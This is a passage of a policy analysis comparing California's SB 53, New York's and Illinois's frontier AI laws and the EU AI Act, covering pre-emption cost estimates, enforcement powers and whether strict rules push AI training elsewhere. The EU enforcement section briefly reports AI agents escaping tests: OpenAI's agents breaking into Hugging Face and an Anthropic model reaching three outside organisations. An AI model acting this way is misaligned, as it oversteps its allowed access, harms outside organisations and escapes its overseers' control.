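Six months earlier, the same economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated the savings at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). In the later paper, the estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because he lowered the assumed productivity gain from 25% to 15%. The estimated tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he switched to a growth forecast in which the yearly gain keeps increasing. Neither change came from new evidence about what state laws cost. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

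The estimate is even less useful for judging frontier laws. CCIA expects state rules to slow adoption because vendors will have to build different features for each state and face lawsuits from individuals. The frontier laws don't require state-specific features, and those in New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue. Their burden falls mostly on large developers.

A better case for one national rule doesn't depend on the $600 billion figure. Three similar laws are manageable, but legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own, and any state can change its definitions next year. A developer has to keep track of all this and negotiate with several regulators over the same model. Schruers told the panel that what matters is a harmonised national approach, and that pre-emption isn't an objective in itself. Harmonisation is a reasonable aim, and a federal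 law could achieve it while keeping everything the three states require.

*When it Comes to AI Policy*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, replies that there is almost no lasting federal AI law, so the choice is not between a patchwork and a coherent federal law. It adds that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. The claim about costs is plausible for the frontier laws, which mostly require documents, but it doesn't address small firms' concerns about use-based rules.

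### States as testing grounds

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators try different approaches and Congress can learn from the results. CSIS makes the same case and argues that the experiments have already been informative, since the strictest frontier AI bills failed and the modest ones became law.

But Congress can learn from that result only which laws can pass, not how well they work. Comparing the laws' effects will be difficult because they apply to the same few companies. A frontier developer that adopts a 72-hour process for New York will probably use it everywhere, so comparing New York with California won't show whether 72 hours is better than 15 days. The incident reports are also confidential, and New York and Illinois won't publish their first anonymised summaries until 2028 and 2029.

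The more alike the state laws are, the weaker the complaint about a patchwork, but the less the states are testing. Supporters of state action therefore can't fully claim both consistency and experimentation. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception. By the end of 2028, Congress should be able to see whether Illinois found enough qualified auditors, what they charged, and whether their published reports revealed anything that developers had not already disclosed.

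### Did the first law cap the later ones?

New York is the best evidence so far that a light law can forestall a heavier one. Its legislature had passed a ban on risky releases and penalties of up to $30 million, but the final law dropped both once California's SB 53 was available as a model. But Hochul may have wanted a weaker law anyway, and she was also under pressure from Washington. She might have vetoed the bill without SB 53 as an acceptable alternative, so SB 53 may have made a New York law more likely as well as lighter.

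Illinois is evidence for the developers' fear that one law leads to the next. Its legislators took the common text, kept New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties, and added the audit. They voted in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not reacting to it. California signed its laws on auditors after the attack, which makes those laws harder to attribute to SB 53.

SB 53 seems to have limited the kinds of duties that states impose more than the number. Each state after California has asked for more reporting or more checking. None has banned the release of dangerous models, and CSIS finds that SB 1047's shutdown requirement has not returned in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

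This affects the earlier calculation of whether a light law benefits industry, which treated the law's cost as fixed. If the light law led other states to add requirements that raised its cost by half, then in that example it would have to cut the heavier law's probability by more than 15 percentage points, instead of ten, to benefit industry. The calculation should include only the additions that the first law caused, and Illinois might have required audits even if California had passed nothing.

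## The European Union's rules for the largest models

A frontier developer that sells its models in France or Germany has duties under the EU's AI Act as well as American state laws. The EU's rules go further than SB 53 in most respects. They require developers to reduce the risks of their largest models, and since August 2026 a regulator in Brussels has been able to order changes or take a model off the European market.

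### What "EU-style" usually refers to

The AI Act contains both use-based and model-based rules. The use-based rules place the most requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They also ban a few uses and require chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. The model-based rules are in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. American critics who call a bill "EU-style" usually mean the high-risk rules, which Colorado partly followed in 2024.

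In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the high-risk rules, then due to start in August 2026. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

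The delay doesn't apply to frontier models. While the Omnibus was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the Omnibus would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. So the EU has postponed the rules that American critics complain about most and has begun to enforce the ones that resemble California's. In 2026 both Colorado and Europe pulled back from their heaviest use-based rules, though Mowshowitz had feared that such rules would spread in place of frontier rules.

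A separate grace period, which predates the Omnibus, gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as EUbusiness notes. This grace period matters less each month as developers replace their old models.

### Which models the EU covers

The chapter has two tiers. CSIS puts the threshold for the lower one at about 10^23 training operations. Developers in this tier must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

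The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the act defines as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Like the American laws, the act uses training computation as a proxy for capability. *Article 51* (European Commission, official copy) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

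The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 200 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion training tokens. The cluster that needed 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in three days.

As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. By that count, the EU's upper tier covers about six times as many models as SB 53. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used.

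A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky, and it can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and the EU's rules address this better than California's do.

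### Four duties and a code that explains them

Developers of upper-tier models must notify the Commission and do four further things:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Releasing the weights openly doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

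The act gives little detail on how to meet its requirements. It doesn't specify which tests count as an evaluation or how much risk is too much. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and campaigners. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to upper-tier models.

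*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes each measure in the safety chapter. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and give the regulator an unredacted copy within five business days. For each model, it must identify the systemic risks, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It must then compare the results with the limits it set in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, and add safeguards before assessing it again.

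This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which SB 53 dropped. The code is less strict because developers set their own limits, whereas under SB 1047 a California court could have decided what was unreasonable. Experts told CSIS that even keen European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. Calling SB 1047 "EU-style" is therefore misleading, at least for frontier models, because the bill was stricter than the EU's rules.

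The code also requires companies to use outside evaluators, one of its most contested points. A company can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Industry complained that the requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the drafters' working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

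The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it meets the act's duties, but it can argue that the act requires less than the code does. Outside evaluation is the obvious test case. CSIS says that the act doesn't require it, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the act does require it for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission acts on her view,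 it will be enforcing part of the code against companies that never signed it, and one of them may well sue.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms. The office still prefers to try dialogue first.

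The European Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues.

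The Commission then turned to that summer's escapes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission convened its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

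Virkkunen told ECO that companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That happened to OpenAI with the Hugging Face attack, so the EU's reporting duty, like California's, can miss incidents that the company itself hasn't noticed.

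By early December the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules or ordered a change to a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the rules reach a model in testing

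The planned proceedings may fail if the act doesn't apply to a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers say the act's research exemptions cover testing. Four members of the European Parliament also believe the rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act. He has no obvious reason to understate what it covers, although he and his colleagues were also arguing for new liability rules, which a gap in the act would help justify.

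The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different argument, that an escape shows the developer failed to assess risks properly.

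The second argument looks safer. The act's duties fall on companies that put models on the market, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory hasn't been put on the market. But OpenAI and Anthropic do sell models in Europe, and both signed a code that requires them to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Commission would still have to show that this duty covered the model that escaped. OpenAI may also have another defence, because the attack took place in July, before the Commission's powers began.

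If the lawyers are right, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's rules covered the most discussed incident of the year. SB 53 did not apply because nobody was hurt, and the EU's rules did not apply because the model was in testing. California's gap is easier to close, because the Legislature could delete a few words about death and injury.

### The EU's duties beside SB 53's

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
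|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No revenue test | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy to the regulator; the public may get only a summary | Published, with redactions |
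| Duty to reduce risks | Yes | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Developer says whether it used any |
| Serious cyberattack that injures nobody | Report within five days | Usually no report |
| Can a regulator demand changes? | Yes, including withdrawal from the market | No |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

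Larger companies face much larger EU penalties. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the 3% limit is €600 million. A company would have to commit hundreds of separate violations of SB 53 to owe as much in California. The two EU limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the 3% limit applies to nearly every company large enough to face SB 53's penalties. Withdrawal from the EU market could cost a company even more than the fine.

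Reporting deadlines under the code depend on the harm. CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to someone's health, rights or property or to the environment. If the act applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after finding out. The code also counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, which no American frontier law does.

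California's SB 53 gives the public more information than the EU's rules do. Under SB 53, a journalist can read a developer's framework and later check whether the developer followed it. In the EU, the fullest version goes to the AI Office, which keeps it confidential. The EU's approach works if the office has enough staff and is willing to use what it receives. California's approach relies on outsiders to notice problems, but they cannot demand to see the redacted parts of a framework.

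SB 53 also explicitly addresses models that a company uses only internally, while their status under EU rules is unclear because of the dispute about testing.

### The case for the state law

California is closer to the developers, and a judge in San Francisco can order a company to change how it trains its models everywhere. The European Commission can fine a developer and close the European market to it, but it can't stop the developer from training a model in Texas and selling it in Ohio. The EU's rules would affect that model only if the company decided that making one version for the whole world was cheaper.

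But California hasn't yet obtained better information than the EU by being closer to OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta complained that the company's answers to his subpoenas revealed little, and the EU's AI Office reportedly found the first documents it received from OpenAI insufficient too.

The strongest evidence for having a regulator in the United States is that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. American export controls caused the delay, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The act gives the Commission a right of access, but that right is of little use if the American government forbids the company to grant it.

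Supporters of state law also say that a state can amend its rules faster than the EU can. California went from a veto to a new law in a year, and Illinois passed its act 16 days after the first substantive amendment. The AI Act took more than three years, and the Omnibus, which mainly moved some dates, took about eight months from proposal to law. But states don't have this advantage for the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission can change by itself, while in California a department can only recommend a change to the Legislature.

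Finally, SB 53 is lighter, which appeals to anyone who doubts that legislators know which precautions work. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, in *Empires of Exceptionalism*, go further and argue that the EU's reasons for a binding law don't apply to America. In their account, the EU needed one law to stop its member states from writing 27 different ones, and to restrain governments in countries with recent histories of mass surveillance. They also accuse the EU of wanting to slow AI down so that European companies could catch up.

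Much of this criticism is persuasive about the act's ban on social scoring and its high-risk rules, but less so about the chapter on frontier models, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in Belgium. CSIS's finding that member states' governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers also counts against the charge of sabotage. The worry about fragmentation does apply to the United States, where critics call the problem a patchwork.

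Lightness is also a weaker point in California's favour because developers who sell in Europe have to meet the heavier EU rules anyway, so the lighter law doesn't spare them anything. SB 53 adds little to their costs, since a company with a framework for the EU has already done most of the work SB 53 requires. This makes *L* smaller in the earlier calculation of whether a light law benefits industry, and so makes the light law more worthwhile. A federal law that removed SB 53 would also save these companies less than it might seem, because the European duties would remain.

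### The case for the EU's rules

The EU's AI Office is responsible for supervising these models. It has a scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and it can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model. If a developer's tests look weak, the office can run its own. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers send incident reports to a disaster agency, and nobody is responsible for reading their frameworks.

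The AI Office may not have enough people. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and AFP later put the total at around 125. Benifei considers this nowhere near enough. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Although 40 specialists are few for the whole industry, SB 53 does not provide for any.

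The EU also has a larger market. A developer might stop serving California's 39 million people for a few months to avoid an order it disliked, but it would find it harder to stop serving some 450 million Europeans. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry that a state's law would be weakest when a developer had most to gain from breaking it.

But the EU has its own weakness, because most of the developers are American. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further. Californian officials also face pressure from Washington, but Trump can't threaten them with tariffs. The Commission's stronger powers are of limited use if it is afraid to use them, and its first decision on whether to impose a fine will be better evidence of its willingness than the text of the act.

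Americans also have no vote in the EU. People in Ohio can ask Congress to override a California law, but they have no such remedy if a developer changes its models worldwide to satisfy the EU's AI Office.

On paper, the EU's law is clearly better at protecting the public from a dangerous model, because it requires developers to reduce risks and lets someone check that they do. But it isn't a substitute for a state law, because it gives Americans no regulator of their own and the Commission has no duty to act on a danger that stays outside Europe.

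### Who borrowed from whom

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano write that the AI Act inspired SB 1047, or put "peer pressure" on California's legislators. Others say California led, but neither account fully fits the dates.

| Date | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Negotiations on rules for general-purpose models | President Biden's order sets a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act | |
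| February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| June 2024 | EU enacts the AI Act | |
| Autumn 2024 | Experts start work on the Code of Practice | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| July 2025 | Experts publish the code | Wiener amends SB 53 to follow the California Report |
| August 2025 | Duties on frontier models begin | |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
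| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin | |

The EU had the first binding law, and its duties began five months before SB 53's. California, however, could punish violations seven months before the EU could. California also had the first detailed bill, since Wiener's draft required a written safety protocol when the AI Act contained only broad duties.

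The computing threshold has the clearest origin, Biden's executive order, which came before both laws. CSIS says that EU negotiators used the order as a benchmark, as the American drafters did, though the EU settled on a lower number. Trump has since revoked the order, but two governments now apply versions of its threshold.

Safety frameworks came mainly from the companies. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and 20 leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. SB 1047 would have required a version of these frameworks, and the EU's code required one from its signatories a year before the Commission gained any enforcement powers. A 2025 study from Oxford, which CSIS cites, found that companies' own frameworks already matched much of the code.

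Outside evaluation is a better candidate for borrowing from the code. Legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025, the same month the code was published with a similar requirement. But they could also have taken the idea from within California, since SB 1047 had included yearly audits and the California Report had just recommended outside evaluation. They soon removed the requirement. The graduated deadlines for incident reports may owe more to the code. SB 1047 set a single 72-hour limit, while the code and SB 53 both vary the deadline with the severity of the harm and allow up to 15 days. This similarity suggests borrowing, but drafters could easily have reached the same arrangement independently.

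SB 1047 took little of its text from the AI Act. Its shutdown requirement and its duties on data centres had no European counterpart, and its computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano may still be right that the EU's example made some Californian legislators feel they were falling behind, but they offer no evidence, such as a statement from someone who voted for the bill.

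CSIS describes the process as "coevolution" and doubts that the similarities come from a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad. The same few people and companies took part in California and the EU. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and began work on the EU's code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency and a co-author of the California Report. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied in both places.

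This is the most plausible account, although shared personnel show only that ideas could have passed between Sacramento and Brussels, not in which direction. If the same advisers and companies shaped both sets of rules, the agreement on the same four measures deserves less weight, because it is closer to one judgement that both governments accepted than to two independent judgements that the measures are right.

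## Whether strict rules move AI training elsewhere

A common economic objection to strict AI laws is that developers will go elsewhere. A developer can move its training cluster (the thousands of linked chips on which it trains a model), its headquarters or its staff, or it can stop releasing its models where the law applies. A state that loses a cluster loses construction work and property tax. If researchers leave, it loses their income tax and perhaps the companies they would have founded. If a developer withholds its models, residents go without them, but normally only this step frees the developer from a frontier law.

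### What companies threatened, and what they did

Opponents of SB 1047 warned mostly that companies and staff would leave California, and said little about computing clusters moving. OpenAI (2024) told Scott Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Its letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Midha (2024), then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups would have to relocate to "more AI-friendly states or countries". The industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, called the early draft's threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee".

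The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), warned that even a slight migration of startups could hurt California's budget. It counted more than 4,200 AI startups in the state that had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is an average of about $38 million, pulled up by a few giants. SB 1047 covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, so the typical startup could have spent everything it had raised on one model without coming under the bill. Startups that built on other companies' open models had a better reason to worry, since the bill might have discouraged those companies from publishing the weights.

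According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the prediction of an exodus a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians from elsewhere. In the Los Angeles Times, Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, thought the bill wouldn't change the supply of talent and capital that draws companies to California. Paul Lekas, of a software trade association, disagreed in the same newspaper and expected companies to weigh the cost of compliance against the value of doing business elsewhere.

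Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company had to carry out a threat to leave. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI promised California's Attorney General that it would remain in the state. The promise was part of an agreement about turning OpenAI into a more conventional for-profit company, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome SB 53 is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

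Andreessen Horowitz moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in 2025 and blamed Delaware's courts. A company can do this with paperwork and keep its offices where they are. One of Lofgren's fears was that AI companies would incorporate outside California, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already incorporated in Delaware years before SB 1047 was drafted.

The best-known departure was Elon Musk's. In July 2024 he announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, citing a state law about schoolchildren's gender identity. A month later he backed SB 1047, California's frontier AI safety bill.

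More founders may leave for reasons unrelated to AI law. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, said a proposed Californian tax on billionaires' wealth would cause "a stampede of unicorns out of California" (Fortune, December 2025). His firm had lobbied against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. If a billionaire founder moves to Texas now, the proposed tax is a more obvious explanation than an AI law whose largest penalty is $1 million.

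Developers' threats to leave can affect a law even if none of them leave. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee doesn't attribute these changes to fear that developers would leave, but Newsom had worried about driving innovation away when he vetoed SB 1047.

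### Where the clusters are

California-based developers already train many of their models in other states. These are some of the largest sites they had opened or begun building by the end of 2025.

| Developer | Main offices | Training site | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis, Tennessee | Grid, plus gas turbines on site |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas | Grid in a windy region, plus gas on site |
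| Anthropic | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana, built by Amazon | Grid |
| Meta | Menlo Park | New Albany, Ohio | Grid, plus gas on site |
| Meta | Menlo Park | Richland Parish, Louisiana | Three new gas plants built by the local utility |

Electricity prices explain much of this. A cluster that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Industrial electricity in California cost over ten cents a kilowatt-hour more than in Texas in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At a ten-cent difference, running that cluster would cost about $880 million a year more in California than in Texas.

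Developers also want flat land, a quick connection to the grid and permission to build. xAI put its Memphis cluster in an empty factory and says it had the first part running in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time, and environmental groups accused it of running them without the required permits. Rules on air pollution and power lines can therefore affect where developers build clusters.

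Frontier laws probably had little to do with these choices. Companies announced or started work on the sites in Tennessee, Texas and Indiana in the first half of 2024, when California had no frontier law, and Meta announced the one in Louisiana after the veto of SB 1047. Worry about the bill also seems an unlikely reason to build outside California, since it would have applied to a model trained in Memphis, where Musk was building when he endorsed it.

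Large-scale training already takes place outside California, and the state's AI laws are not the main reason. California's remaining advantage is in people and offices, which are harder to move than training.

### What brings a developer under each law

A developer can't avoid a law by moving its training cluster if the law applies wherever the model is sold. Laws differ in what triggers them, though, and two of the triggers cover more than sales.

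SB 53 applies to "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). This wording doesn't require the developer to train the model in California, or even to do business there. The law still can't cover every developer in the world, because a Californian court needs some connection between the company and the state. Californian courts also presume that the Legislature didn't intend to regulate conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. But a developer that offers its model to Californians would find it hard to argue that it has no duty to publish a transparency report.

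New York's RAISE Act is more explicit, covering models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. The act covers a company that trains in Texas and sells in New York and, on its wording, one that has no customers in New York but develops part of its model in Manhattan. A New York bank that only uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

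The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe, so it mostly doesn't cover a model trained in France and sold only in America. Kyrychenko and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model in Ukraine on a pirated website and then can't sell it in the EU. They treat the voluntary Code of Practice as if it bound everyone, but a recital in the act itself states that developers who sell in the EU must respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained their models.

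The first three rows below assume that the developer still sells its model in the territory.

| What the developer does | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in Texas | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves its headquarters to Texas | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves all its staff to Texas | Applies to releases; other duties less certain | Still applies | Still applies |
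| Stops selling there | May apply while it has offices in California | Applies if it develops or operates the model in New York | Mostly stops applying |

Moving staff out of California could weaken SB 53's hold on a developer. The law's whistleblower rules are part of the state's labour code, which may not protect an engineer who lives and works in Austin. California would also have weaker grounds to demand a report on how the company uses a model inside its Texas offices.

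Opponents of SB 1047 complained both that it would govern the whole country and that companies would leave California to escape it. But companies would have less reason to leave if the bill applied to them wherever they were based. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, made this point and said that escaping the bill would mean leaving America. That is slightly overstated, since a company could leave California and stop selling there, though few would want to.

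### When leaving would pay

Whether a developer should leave depends on the comparison that Lekas described. Let *C* be the yearly cost of complying, *R* the yearly revenue from the territory, and *m* the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving those customers. If the developer would also have to move offices and staff, let *M* be the yearly cost of doing that. Leaving pays if

*C* > *mR* + *M*.

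The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue, earns 5% of it in California and 20% in the EU, and keeps half of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. It spends $1 billion a year on training. Complying with SB 53 takes 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million. Nathan Calvin estimated that complying with a stricter law like SB 1047 would cost a single-digit percentage of training costs, so the example uses 5% for such a law and for the EU. *M* is zero, which makes leaving look as attractive as possible.

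| | SB 53 | A law like SB 1047 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake | $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Profit at stake (*mR*) | $500 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of complying (*C*) | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| How much *C* must grow before leaving pays | 50 times | 10 times | 40 times |

The developer should stay in every case, even if the estimates of *C* are several times too low. The EU's largest fine for this company would be 3% of its turnover, or $600 million. If it paid that every year on top of the cost of complying, it would still be better off staying. The value of each market is probably higher than the table's figure, because a multinational customer may not want a model that its Californian or European staff can't use.

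Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would add $3 billion a year to worldwide revenue, each month's delay would cost $125 million at the same margin. A law that delayed the worldwide release by four months would therefore cost the developer as much as its whole Californian business is worth. If the law delayed only the Californian release, the developer would do better to wait and sell everywhere else in the meantime. SB 53 lets a developer release a model as soon as it publishes its report. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases could have caused a four-month delay, at least for a developer with reason to doubt that its model was safe.

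The answer also changes for a developer with large training costs and few customers. With $600 million in revenue and the same percentages, the profit at stake in California is only $15 million. Such a company would comply with SB 53 and keep selling in California, but it would save money by leaving the market if a law cost it $50 million a year. This is a good argument for SB 53's revenue threshold, which SB 1047 lacked.

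If the company is based in San Francisco, *M* also matters, because the company would have to persuade its researchers to move, and nearby competitors would be glad to hire those who refused.

### The race to the bottom and its opposite

A *race to the bottom* occurs when governments weaken their rules to compete for companies that can move, until all of them have weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. This requires that a company can escape a rule by moving, and that it saves more than the move costs. American company law is the usual example, because a company can incorporate in Delaware and follow Delaware's rules on shareholders without sending anyone there. A company can't escape the frontier AI laws by moving, because they apply wherever it offers its product.

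David Vogel, a political scientist, described the opposite process in *Trading Up* in 1995 and called it the *California effect*. His main example was California's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers designed cleaner cars to keep selling in the state, and then had less reason to resist similar standards elsewhere. The effect needs a large market and a rule that applies to both imported and local products. It also helps if local producers gain an advantage when others have to meet the same standard.

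Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, made a related argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect*, a book published in 2020. She lists five conditions for a government's rules to spread through markets:

- its market is large
- it has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules
- it chooses strict rules
- the rules protect people who can't easily move away, such as consumers
- the company can't cheaply make a separate version for other places.

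The last condition matters most for frontier AI. A developer won't train a $1 billion model twice, so a rule about training would spread to other jurisdictions. A rule about features might not spread, because a developer can easily switch off a feature for French users. A published safety framework also reaches people elsewhere, because anyone can read it online.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected parts of the act to change what companies did outside Europe, particularly large American companies that sold "high-risk" systems. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so their main prediction is still untested. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano object that the EU's reasons for regulating are specific to the EU. That is an argument against other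 legislatures copying the act, but a company may follow EU rules worldwide without sharing those reasons.

There is some evidence that the effect works for frontier models. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its rules with emerging global standards. It said that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which had requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". A year earlier, it had warned that engineers would leave California. OpenAI may have hoped that the EU's rules would count in place of stricter Californian ones, but Vogel's theory also predicts that a company will seek this kind of alignment once a large market has imposed a standard on it.

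California meets some of Bradford's conditions. It has a big market and consumers who stay put, but SB 53 isn't strict and no state agency has much expertise to enforce it. The law's influence on New York also differs from the effect Vogel described, because New York's rules moved down to California's level. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, and the governor used California's law as a reason to weaken it. New York took its $500 million revenue threshold from California to create "a unified benchmark", according to National Law Review. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Danny Tobey says the two laws may become "a de facto federal standard".

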